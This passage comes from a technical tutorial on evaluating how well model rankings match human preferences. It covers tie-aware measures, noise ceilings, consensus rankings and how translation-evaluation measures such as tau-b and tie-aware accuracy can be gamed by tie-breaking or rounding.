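- If neither ranking is the standard, as when comparing two people or mapping many people and models against each other, use tau-x, or scaled tau-x if there are gaps. Symmetry and the triangle inequality are worth having here.
- If a person is the standard and their ties mean "equally good", use tie-aware accuracy when a wrong tie or a split tie is as bad as a reversal, and tau-x when it is half as bad.
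- If the person's ties mean "I couldn't decide" and the model returns a tie-free list, use strict preference overlap. If the model also ties many pairs because of a coarse scale, use tau-b.
- If someone will act only on the model's first choice, measure how often that choice is one of the person's favourites.

When the meaning of the ties is unknown, it is safer to report one measure that counts them and one that ignores them. If the same model scores higher on both, what the ties mean matters less. Otherwise, asking a few of the raters what they meant by a tie will help more than calculating another coefficient.

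## Separating a model's errors from human inconsistency and disagreement

A model that matches people's preferences exactly will score below 100% on any measure if some of the recorded answers are wrong. People misread drafts, click the wrong button and choose differently from one day to the next. They also have different tastes. We can correct a score for random mistakes, but not for differences in taste, because people with different tastes don't share a single correct ranking.

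### Correcting for random mistakes

Suppose people have a strict preference on every pair but randomly report the opposite with probability e = 0.2. A perfect model then matches only 80% of their answers. This is the noise ceiling, the highest agreement any model could be expected to reach with these labels.

A less accurate model matches the underlying preference on a share *a* of the pairs. It agrees with the recorded answer if it is right and the person reported correctly, or if it is wrong and the person misreported:

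observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If the observed agreement is 0.74, then a = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90, so the model matches 90% of the underlying preferences.

We can't observe e, but we can estimate it from how often two people agree. If they share the same underlying preferences, they agree when both report correctly or both misreport:

h = (1 − e)² + e² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

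Rearranging gives 1 − 2e = √(2h − 1), so the correction needs only the two agreement rates:

a = ½ + (observed agreement − ½) / √(2h − 1) = ½ + 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.90

This is the correction for unreliable measurements that Spearman published for correlations in 1904, applied to pairs.

The model's agreement with a person (0.74) is higher than the agreement between two people (0.68), even though the model is wrong about one pair in ten. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows in simulations that models can exceed the agreement between two annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy. Researchers often treat that agreement as the ceiling. Models can exceed it because a comparison between two people contains two sets of human mistakes, while a comparison between a model and a person contains only one. In the example,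 a model exceeds 0.68 whenever it makes fewer mistakes than a single person does.

Using several raters per pair raises the ceiling on measurable agreement. If each person independently misreports 20% of the time, the majority of three people is right 90% of the time and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against such combined labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound holds if human mistakes are independent of the model's and the model does better than chance, but not if the model has learned the same mistakes.

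*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which compares computational models with brain measurements, also describes how to find upper and lower bounds on the ceiling without a formula. For the upper bound, we find the answers that best match everyone in the study and score them against those same people. This score is slightly too high because the answers also fit people's mistakes. For the lower bound, we fit the answers to all but one person and test them on the person left out. Suppose five people each misreport 20% of the time, so the true ceiling is 80%. The majority of all five matches an individual's answer 81% of the time, and the majority of four, with ties settled by a coin flip, matches the fifth person's answer 74% of the time.

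*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the lower bound beside the raw scores instead of correcting them. This is a good default for preference rankings too. In the example, correcting the raw score means dividing it by 0.6, which makes any sampling error in it about 1.7 times as large.

### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that people are equally likely to misreport every pair. Suppose instead that they never misreport the easy half of the pairs but misreport the hard half 40% of the time, so the average is still 20%. A model that gets every easy pair right and guesses on the hard ones has a true and an observed agreement of 0.75. The correction with e = 0.2 would raise the observed figure to 0.92. Correcting the two halves separately gives 1.00 and 0.50, which average to the true value of 0.75.

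Real errors are more common on hard items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. A language-model judge matched the most common label much more often when people agreed. When it gave yes-or-no verdicts, it matched the label on 93% of the unanimous turns. Some of this pattern would appear even if the judge found every turn equally easy, because the most common label is more likely to be wrong when people are split.

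Human mistakes may also be shared. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, everyone picks the longer draft but would choose the other after a careful reading. Any two people then agree perfectly, so the correction does nothing. A model that matches people's considered preferences scores 0.80, while a model that has learned to favour long drafts as they do scores 1.00. A corrected score above 1 is a warning that the model and the raters may share mistakes. For example, an observed agreement of 0.86 with a human error rate of e = 0.2 gives an impossible 1.10.

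The formula also fails when ties are allowed, because it assumes only two possible verdicts. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared research ideas and found that two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, counting ties as a verdict. That makes 2h − 1 negative, so it has no real square root. GPT-5.6 Sol matched people more often, at 64%, as did Claude Opus 4.8, at 65%. Most of the disagreements involved a tie on one side. Two people directly contradicted each other in only 10% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted people in 10% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 7%.

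The ceiling and the model's score must use the same pairs and the same rule for ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that an early figure of about 80% agreement between language models and people fell to about 60% once ties and inconsistent answers were kept. Comparing the 80% with a human figure that included ties would have made the models look better than people only because ties were treated differently.

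### Asking the same person again

Repeat judgments measure a person's inconsistency directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared an assistant's answers written with and without access to their personal details. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which, as in the example above, suggests an error rate of about 20%. The two-verdict formula fits only roughly, because an answer of "about the same" the second time would also count as a change.

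People repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance, but the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of these correctly. That is close to 74%, but a model could score higher than 74%, because that figure is how often two noisy answers match. Under the formula, the highest score a model could expect is 85%, and this model matches 83% of the underlying preferences.

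That 83% is very uncertain. The 74% comes from 34 matches in 46 pairs, so the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 61% to 87%. This range alone would put the model's corrected agreement anywhere from 98% to 77%. A few dozen repeated pairs are enough to show that people are inconsistent, but too few for a precise correction.

Repeats also need care, because people may remember their earlier answers or habitually choose the draft on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) left a long delay and reversed the order of the two responses. It also included "catch" pairs of identical responses, to which raters gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference study, identical drafts should get a tie. The raters' scores on other repeated pairs changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they were judging similarity, and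 a noise ceiling from one task shouldn't be used for another.

### Comparing confidence as well as order

When people can barely distinguish two items, the order they give is partly luck, yet a model gains or loses a full point depending on whether it matches that order. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. Their items are translation systems that have all translated the same sentences. Both people and an automatic scorer score the translations.

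For each pair of systems, X and Y, a permutation test shows how convincing X's lead is. For every sentence, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores, then recalculates the difference in their averages. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave X a lead at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that X is almost certainly better, 0.5 means that there is no visible difference, and a value near 1 means that Y is almost certainly better. The measure compares the p-values from the human scores and the automatic ones:

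soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(scorer)|

| p from human scores | p from automatic scores | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.48 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 |

In the third row, neither the human ratings nor the scorer's show much difference between the systems, so the scorer is penalized very little for ranking them in the opposite order. Across six sets of translations, soft accuracy yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between scorers than plain accuracy did. On one set, plain accuracy gave 21 scorers only 11 distinct values, while soft accuracy gave each scorer a different value.

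Soft accuracy has two weaknesses. A scorer that gave p = 0.5 for every pair would always get at least 0.50, and close to 1 if the human scores were also inconclusive. The p-values also depend on the amount of data, because with enough sentences even a trivial difference between systems becomes nearly certain. The shuffles behind them account for the choice of sentences but not of raters, so another group might confidently prefer the other system.

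### Ranking people beside automatic scorers

We can give a person the same test as the model and use their score as a human baseline, instead of estimating a ceiling. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli did this for automatic translation scorers in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), using seven test sets from 2020 to 2024.

For each test set, one group of human annotators supplied the reference scores using MQM, a method in which experienced raters mark every error and its severity. Proietti and colleagues then ranked the other human groups and the automatic scorers in a single list by their agreement with that reference. The same rater appearing in two groups would inflate human agreement, so they kept only the passages for which they could divide the raters into non-overlapping groups.

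The study used soft pairwise accuracy to compare rankings of whole translation systems, and tie-aware pairwise accuracy to compare rankings of different translations of the same passage. The table gives some of the results, in percent. ESA and DA+SQM are quicker human methods that give each translation a score out of 100.

| Test set | Evaluator | Soft accuracy, systems | Tie-aware accuracy, translations |
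|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | People, MQM | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| | BLEURT-20 (automatic) | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| English–German 2022 | People, MQM | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| | People, DA+SQM | 66.6 | 46.0 |
| | MetricX-23-XXL (automatic) | 92.3 | 59.3 |
| English–German 2023 | People, MQM, group 3 | 93.5 | 58.4 |
| | People, MQM, group 4 | 88.9 | 46.7 |
| | MetricX-23-QE-XXL (automatic) | 92.1 | 62.5 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | People, ESA | 80.1 | 63.8 |
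| | CometKiwi-XXL (automatic) | 86.1 | 67.2 |

People using MQM were consistently near the top only in 2020. In later years, automatic scorers often matched or beat the human groups, and this remained true when Proietti and colleagues used a different human group as the reference. They nevertheless consider it premature to claim that the scorers have reached human level, for several reasons:

- Tie-aware accuracy may favour automatic scorers, whose scores fall on a continuous scale. The researchers set a tolerance for each scorer below which two scores count as tied, and this may suit continuous scores better than the coarse ones people give.
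- Some of the human annotations may be poor. In the 2023 English–German set, which has only 145 passages, most human groups were in the same significance band as scorers that only compare surface wording.
- The test sets may be too easy. On the 2024 set, a scorer that judged only the fluency of the translation did as well as the ESA annotators on soft accuracy and better on tie-aware accuracy.
- A high rank may show that a scorer imitates the MQM method, or the particular raters behind the reference, and not that it judges translations better.

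The 2023 results also show how much a human baseline depends on which people supply it. The two MQM groups in the table differ by almost 12 points on tie-aware accuracy, while the automatic scorer is only 4 points above the better group. A model can also beat a human baseline without reaching the noise ceiling. In the earlier example, the model beat a second person by 0.74 to 0.68 but was still 6 points below the ceiling. One of the remedies Proietti and colleagues suggest is to use a consensus of several annotators as the reference, which would leave more room to tell good scorers apart.

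### Allowing for the choice of people and items

A score of 0.74 would have been different with other raters or other drafts, and a bootstrap interval estimates by how much. To compute it, we draw a new set of raters at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, do the same for the prompts, and recalculate the score from the chosen raters' answers to the chosen prompts. We repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

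Resampling individual answers as if they were independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose 20 people judge the same 50 pairs and the model agrees with 74% of the 1,000 answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about ±3 points. But if the model's agreement rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across people and 20 points across pairs, the margin is about ±7. A four-point lead over another model might then be due to the choice of people and pairs. To check, we score both models on the same resampled people and pairs each time and calculate the interval for the difference.

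If each person ranks several drafts per prompt, we should resample whole prompts, because the pairs from one ranking are related. We should also recalculate the noise ceiling for each resample, since it comes from the same people. None of this is possible with a single label per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) question the common assumption that human and model responses are reliable enough for testing against one authoritative label.

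### Using a few human answers to correct many model answers

Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers often have a language model make most of them. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combine many such comparisons with a few human ones. The items they rank are themselves language models, and the goal is to order them by how often people prefer their answers to those of the others. The method has three steps:

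1. Calculate each model's win rate from the judge's comparisons, then correct it with the comparisons that people also made. Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 60% overall. On the comparisons with human answers, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 55%. The judge is 6 points too generous, so the corrected win rate is 54%. (The full method can also give the judge less weight if its answers are not very informative.)
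2. Calculate a joint confidence region for all the corrected win rates, and find which pairs of models it can separate.
3. Give each model a rank-set, which contains every position it could still hold. If four models have corrected win rates of 60%, 52%, 50% and 36%, and only the middle two are too close to separate, their rank-sets are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 3} and {4}.

With enough data, the rank-sets all contain the true positions at least as often as the user specifies, for example 95% of the time. This holds however well or badly the judge agrees with people, though a bad judge makes the sets wider.

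Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They repeatedly drew 6,336 comparisons and used the human answers for only 990 of them. When they used GPT-4's judgments alone, the most likely rank of 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, differed from their rank based on all the human answers. With the correction, it differed for 3. The rankings from GPT-4 alone looked more certain, so an ordinary confidence interval would not have revealed the problem.

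The method assumes that comparisons are independent draws from a fixed population and that people answer honestly. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and with little data the sets can be too wide to be useful. The method corrects the judge's errors but not people's. But if everyone misreports at the same rate and there are no ties, random mistakes pull all win rates towards 50% without changing their order.

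### Disagreement that isn't noise

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differences between people often reflect real disagreement, subjective judgment or several plausible answers, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as a nuisance. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues separate stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent each annotator is.

Suppose people repeat their own answers 82% of the time, which implies an error rate of 10%. If mistakes were the only difference between people, two of them would also agree 82% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time instead, correcting for mistakes raises this to ½ + 0.18/0.64 = 0.78, so their stable preferences differ on about 22% of pairs.

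The highest possible score then depends on whether the model must give one ranking for everybody or can adapt to each person. If the disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs, a single ranking can match at most 80% of the answers, the same ceiling as when all the disagreement was noise. A model that adapts could reach 90%.

Sometimes no single order can do well. Suppose one person ranks three drafts ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A ranking can't contain that cycle, so it can side with the majority on at most two of the three pairs. Its average agreement is therefore at most

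(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9

or 56%, even though all three people are perfectly consistent. A model that returned ABC would agree completely with the first person and on one pair in three with each of the others. The noise correction is useless here, because two people agree on only a third of pairs and 2h − 1 is negative.

### Agreement with a consensus ranking

A common way to deal with disagreement is to combine people's rankings into a consensus ranking and then compare the model's ranking with it. The consensus ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to everybody's rankings. Finding this ranking is NP-hard for long lists, but for five drafts a computer can try every order.

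The consensus ranking may not be unique. In the three-person cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB are equally good. A model that returns ABC scores 1.00 if we pick ABC as the standard and 0.33 if we pick either of the others.

Even a unique consensus may be fragile. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, give a four-item example in which changing less than 5% of the data can reverse the order of more than half the pairs in the consensus. The consensus is most fragile when people are nearly indifferent, so Goibert and colleagues suggest allowing ties between items that the data barely separate. In an evaluation, recalculating the consensus in every bootstrap draw also helps, because it shows how often the consensus changes.

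Incomplete rankings can give one person too much influence. In the earlier example with ten judges, nine compared one pair each, and their preferences matched the order ABCDE. The tenth tied all five drafts. Escobedo and colleagues show that the tenth judge's ranking is the unique consensus under tau-x, even though three of the four judges who compared A with B preferred A. A model that returned ABCDE would have a tau-x of 0 against this consensus, while a model that tied all five drafts would have the maximum of 1. With scaled tau-x, the consensus is ABCDE.

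AI training also combines people's preferences, usually implicitly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to individual answers orders items by their average share of wins against the others, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Replacing the answers with majority labels before fitting gives the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat by a majority.

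The two rules can disagree. Suppose three people rank the drafts ABC and two rank them BCA. A majority prefers A to each of the other drafts, so A comes first both under Copeland and in the consensus ranking. But all five people prefer B to C, and two prefer B to A, so B's average share of the votes is 70%, compared with 60% for A. A reward model fitted to the individual answers would put B first. It could therefore score lower against the consensus even though it had learned exactly what its training rewarded.

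### Matching the share of people who hold each preference

A consensus ranking doesn't show how many people disagree with it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several reward functions, each with its own ranking and weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that rank one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

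The next table applies this to the three-person cycle, alongside agreement with the consensus and average agreement with individuals. ABC serves as the consensus.

| What the model returns | Agreement with ABC | Mean agreement with individuals | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC every time | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| ABC, BCA and CAB, a third of the time each | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| ABC or CBA, by coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
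| CBA every time | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

In the cycle, representing everybody does not lower mean agreement, but usually it does. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a model that always picks A agrees with 70% of them, while one that picks A 70% of the time agrees with only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on average. The first has a calibration error of 0.09 and the second has none. Mean agreement is the better measure for a system that must give everybody the same ranking. Calibration suits a system meant to offer a range of views, for example by showing several answers. Agreement with a consensus is useful when a group has decided to act on one ranking and accepts the rule that produced it.

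The measured calibration error also includes noise from having few annotators. If 70% of people prefer A but only four of them answer, the observed share varies by chance, and even a model that predicts 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or about 0.05. We can estimate the noise by averaging s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over the pairs, where s is the observed share and n is the number of annotators, and subtract it from the measured error. This requires at least two annotators per pair.

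Halpern and colleagues tested their method on four datasets. The average share of annotators who chose the majority answer ranged from 63% in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, to 84% in a set of Reddit summaries, which had between seven and eight. These shares look high partly because each pair had few annotators. Four people flipping coins would give an average majority share of 69%, so the 63% can't come from two-way votes, and MultiPref's ties probably count as half votes. Coin flips would give only about 65% for the Reddit data, so its annotators did tend to agree.

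Two to four reward models together had a lower calibration error than any single reward function that always picks the same winner, but such a function is easy to beat because it can only predict shares of 0% or 100%. A single Bradley–Terry model that predicts probabilities could also match a 70% share. Its 50% predictions for a cycle would still be wrong, but its calibration error in the three-person example would be only 0.03.

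A model can match how a group splits on every pair without matching the group's full rankings. If half of a group ranks three drafts ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, every pair is split evenly. Every pair is also split evenly in a group where all six possible orders are equally common. Nobody in the first group would rank B first, but a third of the second group would. Researchers can't distinguish these two groups from pairwise answers, so if they need to know people's first choices, they have to ask for them.

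## Testing whether a measure can be gamed

A measure can have good theoretical properties and still give a high score to a system that uses no information about people's preferences. The direct test is to build such systems and score them. Much of the experience with this kind of testing comes from machine translation, where researchers have ranked automatic scorers by their agreement with people for more than a decade. They have changed the measure of agreement several times, often because of how it treated ties.

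### How translation researchers changed their measure

The rankings come from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each year, a dozen or more systems translate the same source texts, and both people and automatic scorers submitted by research teams judge the translations. A source text corresponds to a prompt, and its translations to the drafts. The table shows how WMT has measured agreement on individual translations.

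| Years | Measure | A pair that people order but the scorer ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − Tm) / (C + D + Tm) | Counts as a reversal |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D), or gamma | Drops out |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tm) | Counts as half a reversal |
| 2021–2022 | Tau-b | Lowers the score through the denominator |
| 2023–2025 | Tie-aware accuracy with a tie threshold | Counts as a wrong verdict |

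Deutsch and colleagues collected the formulas up to 2022. The first three ignore every pair that people rank as tied. The oldest equals twice the strict preference overlap minus 1, so it is the same measure on a different scale.

The human judgments also changed. Until 2015, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. Later they scored each translation separately, first by rating it out of 100 and then by marking errors under the MQM method. Separate scores made it possible to compare translations of different texts, which later caused problems.

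From 2021 to 2023, WMT used the share of correctly ordered pairs to rank whole translation systems, and then it adopted the soft pairwise accuracy of Thompson and colleagues. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-aware accuracy for individual translations. Human scoring changes again in the 2026 task description (WMT, 2026), with annotators seeing three translations at once before scoring each out of 100. WMT promises results for both individual translations and whole systems but doesn't name the measures.

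### A scorer that breaks every tie

Deutsch and colleagues show the problem with the older measures in a small example. People give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one pair out of 15 wrong. The second gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It correctly orders every pair that people scored differently, but it breaks all six of their ties.

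| Measure | One pair wrong | Every tie broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant pairs, C | 8 | 9 |
| Discordant pairs, D | 1 | 0 |
| Tied only by people, Th | 0 | 6 |
| Tied by both, Thm | 6 | 0 |
| Measures of 2010, 2013 and 2014 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The second scorer gets the same score as a perfect one on the three oldest WMT measures, and about the same score as the first scorer on tau-b. The first scores clearly higher only on tie-aware accuracy.

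Whether a measure should count ties depends on what the ties mean. In the English–German data from 2022, expert annotators tied 64,000 pairs, and in 48,000 of these both translations were free of errors. A scorer that ranks one error-free translation above another reports a difference that the annotators didn't find, which is a good reason to count ties. But if higher scores are better, the first scorer's only mistake is to swap the two best translations, so the second scorer is better for someone who will publish only the top translation.

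The 2010 measure can also be gamed by breaking a scorer's ties at random, which adds no information about the translations. The measure counts a scorer's tie as a reversal, so tying can never help, and random tie-breaking turns about half of the affected pairs into successes. Deutsch and colleagues found that this raised MaTESe, a scorer that ties 72% of English–German pairs, from −0.46 to about 0.15. COMET-22, which ties only 1% of pairs, gained about 0.005.

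### Making hard cases disappear

Tau-b has a different loophole. It is undefined when a scorer gives all the translations of a source text the same score, and the software usually leaves that text out of the average. A scorer can therefore improve its average by doing this for texts whose translations it would have ranked badly.

Rounding a scorer's scores can raise its average tau-b without improving its rankings. Suppose a scorer has a tau-b of 0.60 on six source texts whose translations differ clearly, and 0 on four whose translations are nearly equal. Its average is 0.36. If we round its scores to whole numbers, the nearly equal translations get identical scores, which leaves tau-b undefined for those four texts and drops them from the average. As long as rounding doesn't disturb the other six, the average rises to 0.60.

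Deutsch and colleagues tried this on Metric-X, one of the two best scorers of 2022, by sorting its scores into equal-width buckets. With few buckets, the correlation rose sharply, but the average covered fewer source texts.

The loophole had already affected the published ranking, whether or not anyone meant to use it. MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X on English–German (0.281 versus 0.270), but its average covered 773 source texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

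Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are also undefined for constant scores, so switching to either doesn't close the loophole. Counting undefined cases as zero closes it, but also penalizes a scorer for tying everything when people tie everything or nearly everything. Tie-aware accuracy is always defined, so no source text can drop out.

### Tying everything, and the tie threshold

Tie-aware accuracy can give a higher score for tying every pair than for a correct order without ties. In the English–German data, people tied 53% of pairs, so a scorer that gives every translation the same score gets 0.53. An order without ties gets 0.47 if it ranks all the other pairs correctly, and about 0.23 if it is random.

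Most trained scorers return decimals and almost never tie two translations, which means that none of them could have beaten 0.47. Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration to make up for this. It chooses a threshold and treats any two translations whose scores differ by no more than the threshold as tied:

1. Calculate the difference between the scorer's two scores for every pair of translations of the same source text.
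2. Take each of these differences in turn as a possible threshold.
3. Tie every pair whose difference is within the threshold, and recalculate the accuracy.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

Here is the procedure for the scorer that broke every tie, with scores from 0 to 5:

| Largest difference that counts as a tie | Human ties matched | Human preferences matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
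| 0 | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 0.40 |

Calibration raises this scorer's accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.67 because the scores are evenly spaced. If the first four scores had been between 0.10 and 0.15 and the last two 0.60 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.05 would have given perfect accuracy. The ties that a threshold creates need not form a weak order, as with the cups of coffee in the first section.

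A threshold can also be large enough to tie every pair, so a calibrated scorer can always get at least the constant scorer's score. REUSE, one of the 2022 submissions, had a negative tau-b on English–German, so its order was slightly worse than chance. After calibration it scored 0.534, the same as the constant scorer. Metric-X came first with 0.605, which is a majority of pairs but only 15% of the way from the constant scorer's score to perfect agreement.

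Reports should therefore always give calibrated accuracy beside the score for calling every pair a tie. As Deutsch and colleagues suggest, it also helps to report two separate shares: the share of human ties matched, Thm/(Thm + Th), and the share of human preferences matched, which is strict preference overlap. A constant scorer gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The best threshold depends on how often people rate two translations as tied. For BLEURT-20, another trained scorer, the English–German thresholds for 2021 and 2022 were close, and using one year's threshold on the other year's data changed the accuracy by only about 2%. The Chinese–English thresholds didn't transfer between years, probably because people rated 23% of those pairs as ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues therefore chose each scorer's threshold on the same data they used to rank the scorers, and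 argued that this was fair because they treated every scorer the same way.

### Scorers that can't see what they are judging

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested WMT's methods with what they call sentinels, scorers that lack information needed for the job. They trained three language models on human scores from earlier years. One was given only the translation, one only the source text, and one only a human reference translation. The first can score how well a translation reads but not how accurate it is. The other two don't get the translation, so they have to give every translation of a source text the same score.

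The translation-only scorer came tenth in the 2023 ranking, just above two widely used scorers, COMET and BLEURT-20. The Chinese–English results partly explain why. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores, first for all the translations pooled and then as an average over source texts.

| Scorer | All translations pooled | Grouped by source text |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
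| Translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source only | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |

In the pooled results, a scorer with no access to the translations beats the GPT-4-based GEMBA-MQM. When the results are grouped by source text, that scorer gets no credit and GEMBA-MQM moves into the top group.

Pooling has this effect because some texts are harder to translate than others. Suppose people score two translations of a short sentence 9 and 10, and two translations of a long one 4 and 5. A scorer that gives both translations of the short sentence 10 and both translations of the long one 5 has a pooled correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, even though it never ranks one translation of a sentence above the other.

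Preference data can have the same problem. If people rate answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, a model that has learned only which questions are easy will do well on the pooled ratings. Grouping by prompt is the right choice for ranking drafts, but it doesn't test whether a scorer can tell good work from bad in absolute terms, and each correlation uses few translations.

Perrella and colleagues also found signs that leading scorers use such shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only scorer's (0.750) than with people's (0.650). This similarity is probably due partly to the two scorers being trained on largely the same data. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although people judged many of these perfect or nearly perfect. Longer translations do contain more errors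 on average, so a bias against length can look like accurate scoring.

WMT has since adopted grouping by source text, and it ran two sentinels as official baselines in 2025. Lavie and colleagues report that both sentinels ranked low, as intended. This is true of the source-only sentinel but less true of the translation-only one. Over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, the translation-only sentinel's average accuracy on individual translations was 0.494, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.489 and Claude 4's 0.352.

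### Why a little noise can raise the score

Claude 4's low score may have more to do with the threshold than with how well it judged translations, so we can't conclude from it that Claude 4 judged them worse than a model that couldn't see the source text.

Calibration can add ties to a scorer's output but can't remove them. Perrella and colleagues showed how this affects rankings by adding tiny random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which use only a limited set of values. The noise was too small to change the order of translations with different scores, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair test should rank the noisy versions no higher than the originals, but the noisy versions did much better on samples in which people tied few pairs. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the scorers tested, while the original would have ranked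 second to last.

Suppose people tie a share t of the pairs that a scorer ties. Keeping the ties gets t of these pairs right, and breaking them at random gets (1 − t)/2, so random tie-breaking is better whenever t is below one third. When t is higher, calibration can set a threshold just large enough to restore the ties, so the noisy scorer gets roughly the better of the two results.

For the same reason, a useless scorer with continuous scores gets about h or (1 − h)/2 after calibration, whichever is larger, where h is the share of all pairs that people tie. A random baseline in the 2023 task behaved this way. It scored 0.381 on Chinese–English, where people tied 24% of pairs, and 0.428 on Hebrew–English, where they tied 43%. Tying every Hebrew–English pair gets exactly the same score.

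In the 2025 results, the source-only sentinel ties all the translations of a text, so its accuracy of 0.193 is also the average share of pairs that people tied. A random order would get about 0.40. Claude 4 got only 0.352, although it was among the best at ranking whole translation systems. It most likely gave many translations the same round number, while people rarely tied them. If so, breaking its ties by coin flip would have raised its score. This is an inference from the averages, but the five pair counts would make it easy to check. Ties don't explain why simple comparisons with a reference translation did surprisingly better than trained scorers that year, since both return decimals.

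The effect also makes it harder to tell whether asking a model several times improves its judgment. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) had GPT-4.1 mini judge each translation ten times and combined the results to reduce random variation. This scorer reached 0.533 in the 2025 task, compared with 0.489 for the larger GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt. Averaging ten answers also gives a finer scale with fewer ties, so some of the gain may not come from better judgment. Adding noise to the scores from a single answer would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer ties.

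Choosing the threshold on separate data doesn't fully solve the problem. When Perrella and colleagues did this, the ranking of scorers changed with the share of ties in the separate data. Continuous scorers had an advantage if that share matched the share in the test data and a disadvantage if it didn't. Perrella and colleagues still prefer separate data to calibrating on the test set, and suggest setting the threshold in advance, based on what a given difference in score means. For preference rankings, the cleanest option is to have the model output ties directly, so that nobody has to choose a threshold.

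### Counting the size of each difference

Tie-aware accuracy treats a tiny human preference the same as a huge one. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a measure that doesn't, called Pairwise Difference Pearson. For every pair of translations of the same source text, we take the difference between their human scores, Δh, and the difference between the automatic ones, Δs. We then calculate one correlation over the pairs from all the source texts. Each pair enters in both directions, so the averages are zero and the formula reduces to

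Pairwise Difference Pearson = Σ(Δh × Δs) / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δs²)

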